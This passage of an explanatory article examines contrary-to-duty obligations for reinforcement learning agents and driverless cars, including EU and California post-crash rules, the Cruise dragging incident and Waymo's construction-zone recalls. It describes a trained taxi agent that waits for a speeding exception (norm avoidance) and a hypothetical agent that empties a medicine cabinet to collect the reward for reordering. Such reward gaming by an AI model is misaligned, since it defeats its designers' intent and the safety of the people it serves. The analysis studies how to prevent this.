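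In the test, a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid had to deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, with some exceptions. After two million training steps, it scored 77 out of 79 without a violation. In a second version, waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, and the taxi reached the maximum score of 140.5 by waiting until evening, when an exception for late taxis allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during a lockdown to be allowed outside.

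None of the taxi's norms was contrary-to-duty, but the system could include one. It counts violations, so an unrepaired breach would count as two and a repaired breach as one. In its simplest form it treats all norms as equally important, so the agent would commit one serious violation to prevent two trivial ones. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms for such cases.

### When repair earns more than the breach costs

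Rewarding an agent for making up for a breach can encourage it to commit the breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order next. Suppose a designer subtracts 3 points when the agent lets the cabinet run out and adds 5 when it places the order. Keeping the cabinet full earns nothing, while letting it run out and then ordering earns 2 points. The agent does best by emptying the cabinet, ordering more medicine, and emptying it again after the delivery. Discounting hardly helps, since the agent still gains 1.5 points each time if the order comes one step after the breach and the discount factor is 0.9.

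The table compares this design with three others:

| Design | Cabinet stays full | Runs out, agent orders | Runs out, no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| breach −3, order +5 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| breach −3, order +2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| breach −3, no order −4 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| violations compared before reward | 0 violations | 1 violation | 2 violations |

The second design works only if the agent cannot collect the reward twice for the same breach, since two orders would bring it back to +1.

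The third is a restraining bolt that punishes violations. Repair never earns anything, so the agent has no reason to cause a breach just to repair it. It may still have other reasons to cause one. If neglecting the cabinet frees up time worth 4 points, the agent will let it run out and accept the 3-point penalty.

Under the fourth design, Alcaraz's, no reward can make up for an extra violation. But Alcaraz also proposes a more flexible version with a tolerance margin. In one test, a taxi with a margin of one violation took a shortcut over the pavement. With the same margin, an agent that earns 5 points for each order would have a reason to empty the cabinet again.

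A rulebook planner has no such incentive, because no score can fall below zero, so a repair cannot earn credit. A supervisor would stop the agent from emptying the cabinet as long as some legal action remained. The method of Makarova and Abbas would prevent this only to the extent that the constraint requires. If the constraint allows a 5% chance that the cabinet runs out, an agent that gains from ordering has a reason to let the chance rise to the full 5%.

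In all four designs in the table, the agent is better off ordering once the cabinet is empty. The designs differ only in what the agent does before then. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks contrary-to-duty obligations by forcing the agent into a breach and verifying what it ought to do from there. An agent that empties cabinets to earn the reward for ordering would pass this test, so a tester also has to observe what the agent does when nobody forces a breach.

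## Driverless vehicles after a traffic violation or collision

A human driver who hits someone has to stop, help and give their details. In a driverless car nobody is at the wheel to do this, so regulators have to divide the duties between the software that drives the car and the company responsible for it.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. The primary obligations include following traffic rules and avoiding foreseeable collisions. If the car is in an accident anyway, the 2022 text imposes two further duties:

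- The driving system must aim to stop the car and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.
- It must not resume normal operation until a check has confirmed that the car is in a safe state. The system may do the check itself, or a person on board or a remote operator may do it.

In Governatori's terms, the first is an achievement obligation and the second is a maintenance obligation. The car can still violate the second after it has stopped. The regulation remains in force, as amended up to March 2026.

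In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that a UN vehicle forum had approved the first global regulation for these vehicles, but it is not yet binding. Draft Regulation 185 will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). How a car should behave after a crash will therefore depend heavily on what its manufacturer argues is safe.

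California's rules are more specific about who has to do what. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on 28 April. The regulation itself, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, contains these duties, among others:

| What has happened | Who has a duty | What the duty is |
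|---|---|---|
| a crash | the car | be able to display or transfer its owner's or operator's details |
| a crash | the manufacturer | send the DMV the full crash report required by the federal road safety agency, NHTSA |
| a dangerous failure of the driving system | the car | come to a controlled stop, if practicable away from the active lanes |
| a police notice of an alleged traffic violation | the manufacturer | send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |

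The police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026. An officer can be mistaken, so a manufacturer may have to send in a notice even though its car broke no rule. As with Article 20 of the AI Act, the duty to do so is therefore contrary-to-duty only when the suspicion behind it is correct.

The reparation chain "obey the traffic rules ⊗ submit the notice" would also misrepresent the rule, because a manufacturer whose car ran a red light would then be compliant after repair just for sending in a form. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit or face restrictions. These sanctions do not belong in a chain either, because the DMV is permitted but not obliged to impose them.

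### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injuring her.

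The engineering consultancy Exponent traced this to three software errors, listed in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. Exponent's findings were part of a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

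The following is a reconstruction of the norms involved, not a description of Cruise's software. Let c mean "the car has been in a collision", u "someone is under the car" and p "the car pulls over".

1. O(¬c/⊤): the car ought not to be in a collision.
2. O(p/c): if it is, it ought to pull over.
3. O(¬p/c and u): if it is and someone is under it, it ought not to pull over.

Rule 2 is contrary-to-duty relative to rule 1. It makes sense after an ordinary side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. Rule 3 is an exception to rule 2, since someone can be under the car before anyone has broken rule 2. A car that stays where it is with a person underneath therefore does not also violate rule 2.

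A ranking of worlds makes all three rules true together. From best to worst:

| Rank | Collision? | Someone underneath? | Does the car pull over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

The rules are therefore consistent, and the mistake is to detach the duty to pull over from c alone. After the impact, both c and u were settled, and u reverses the conclusion that the car ought to pull over. As with the valid will in the Riggs case, the collision was not "ethically sufficient" for the duty, in Loewer and Belzer's terms.

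Adding rule 3 to the software would not have been enough, because the car did not know that u was true. A car that pulls over unless it detects someone underneath depends on the very detection that failed. The alternative is to reverse the default, so that the car stays put after a collision until someone has confirmed that it can move safely. The three policies give different results in four situations:

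| Situation | Always pull over | Pull over unless the car detects someone underneath | Stay until a person confirms it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| a scrape on a busy road | clears the lane | clears the lane | blocks the lane for a while |
| someone underneath, and the car detects them | drags them | stays | stays |
| someone underneath, and the car misses them | drags them | drags them | stays, unless the person checking misses them too |
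| nobody underneath, but the car is on a railway crossing | leaves | leaves | stays in the path of a train |

The third policy is the best of these, even though it needs an exception for places like railway crossings. If dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane, pulling over is justified only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in a thousand. The car's perception must be very reliable to meet that standard, and a crash is a reason to trust it less.

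The EU text would not clearly have prevented the accident. The car had already stopped, which arguably satisfied the first duty. The second duty bars the car from resuming "normal operation", but a manufacturer could argue that pulling over after a crash is an attempt to reach a safer place, not normal operation. The text also lets the driving system itself confirm that the car is safe, and a system that has misclassified running over a pedestrian as a side impact may well do so.

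Cruise also had trouble meeting its duty to inform regulators. According to Fortune, it initially told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. In its statement on the review, Cruise reports that it played, or tried to play, regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not point the dragging out verbally. This would satisfy a rule that required only showing the video, at least where the video played properly, but not a rule that required telling regulators what had happened.

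Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in those briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report documents Cruise's discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The report is therefore better evidence of what Cruise did than of what its owner knew.

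### Inside a closed construction zone

Robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo have repeatedly driven into closed parts of freeways. The Washington Times (2026) lists one such entry in the Phoenix area on 11 April 2026, five more there on 19 April, and seven cars that drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars.

Its report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The car may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. These causes call for different repairs, because in the first case the car has the right rule but ranks it too low, while in the second it never applies the rule or any duty that depends on being inside the zone.

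According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the June update enabled Waymo's cars both to avoid entering construction zones and to detect when they were inside one. The cars returned to the freeways on 25 June.

In November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" from "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other markets (Paoletto, *California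 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo then issued two more recalls, covering 4,488 cars according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns cars that may enter closed freeway lanes "and continue driving", in the company's words, quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The other concerns cars that stopped for police hand signals but, like the Cruise car, moved off too early.

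Continuing to drive after entering a closed zone is a separate failure from entering it. Let z mean "the car is in a closed zone" and f mean "it drives at freeway speed". The primary obligation is O(¬z/⊤), and the contrary-to-duty obligation is at least O(¬f/z), not to drive at freeway speed once inside. A car that has entered by mistake can still comply with the second obligation.

A planner could easily choose a dangerous speed, for example if it scores the violation by the time the car spends in the zone, much as Censi and colleagues proposed scoring the time above a speed limit. Crossing a 300-metre closure takes 10 seconds at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a minute at 5 metres per second, so the slower crossing gets a score six times as bad. The planner would therefore drive through a zone full of workers at the higher speed, where an impact would have 36 times the kinetic energy.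 The score needs to include speed and distance from people, or the planner needs a separate, higher-ranked rule about them.

After slowing down, the car can stop in the zone, drive slowly through it or try to rejoin the traffic. Rejoining means merging from low speed into fast traffic, possibly between cones. Stopping is usually safer here than in an open lane, because ordinary traffic should not be coming up behind. So a reasonable default is to slow down at once, stop clear of people and equipment, and wait for instructions. The car should move, however, if it is in the way of a moving truck or a worker waves it on.

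This plan works only if somebody can instruct the car. Since July 2026, California has required manufacturers to make remote staff available to emergency officials within 30 seconds. These staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A construction crew may need the same help, but the rule does not obviously cover them.

The restriction on Waymo is a response to a breach, and it lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. California's rules also let the DMV immediately suspend the permit for cars with an open federal recall of their driving system. A company that fulfills its duty to report a defect therefore gives the DMV a new ground to suspend its permit. Because the rule uses the word "may", the DMV can treat a company that reports promptly more leniently than one that does not. Always suspending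 the permit could discourage companies from reporting defects.

### When another driver breaks the rules

Many dangerous situations begin with somebody else's violation, as the Cruise collision did. The EU regulation requires an automated car to detect the risk of a collision and to brake or steer away, whoever caused the risk. For the car, this is an ordinary conditional duty, since it has not broken any rule.

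Suppose another driver cuts in too closely. Let i mean "the other driver cuts in" and b "the automated car brakes". With a separate operator for each party, the norms are:

- O_driver(¬i/⊤): the driver ought not to cut in.
- O_car(b/i): if the driver does cut in, the car ought to brake.

Keeping the operators apart also avoids a version of the pragmatic oddity. Combining the two duties would imply that it ought to be that nobody cuts in and the car brakes. The car would then be braking for no reason, which could cause a crash on a busy road.

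The second norm can be made more exact with some mechanics. Suppose the other car enters the lane d metres ahead and keeps its speed, while the automated car is v metres per second faster. The automated car takes τ seconds to react and then slows down at a constant a metres per second squared. It avoids a collision if

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance the car gains on the other one before it brakes, and the second is the distance it gains while braking. Dividing by v gives a condition on the time to collision, which the EU regulation defines as the time until impact if neither car changes speed: it must be at least τ + v/(2a). For a car that is 10 metres per second faster and reacts in half a second:

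| Gap when the other car cuts in | Time to collision | Braking needed | What the car ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 3.3 m/s² | brake firmly |
| 12 m | 1.2 s | 7.1 m/s² | brake hard |
| 8 m | 0.8 s | 16.7 m/s² | steer away if that is safe, and otherwise brake as hard as possible |

In the last row, avoiding a collision would require harder braking than ordinary tyres can provide. Braking at 8 m/s² still reduces the speed difference at impact from 10 to about 7.2 metres per second, which cuts the energy of the impact by almost half. Braking can therefore fulfil the duty to reduce the harm even when it cannot fulfil the duty to avoid a collision, which is another reason to score violations by degree.

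Steering away may mean crossing a solid line. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the traffic rules "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users, so a necessary swerve is an exception, not a violation. A police officer who sees only the car crossing the line might still issue a notice, which the manufacturer would have to send in even though there would be no breach to correct.

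A driver who cuts in front of a driverless car may leave it much too close, even if the cars don't collide. Suppose the rules require a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second, and the driverless car is now 10 metres behind. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the car in front, it needs 15 seconds to restore the gap. A monitor that measured only distance would record a 15-second violation by the driverless car, which did nothing wrong. Under a better rule, the car would have to restore the gap within a set time after another driver cuts in, and would be in violation only if it could have done so but did not.
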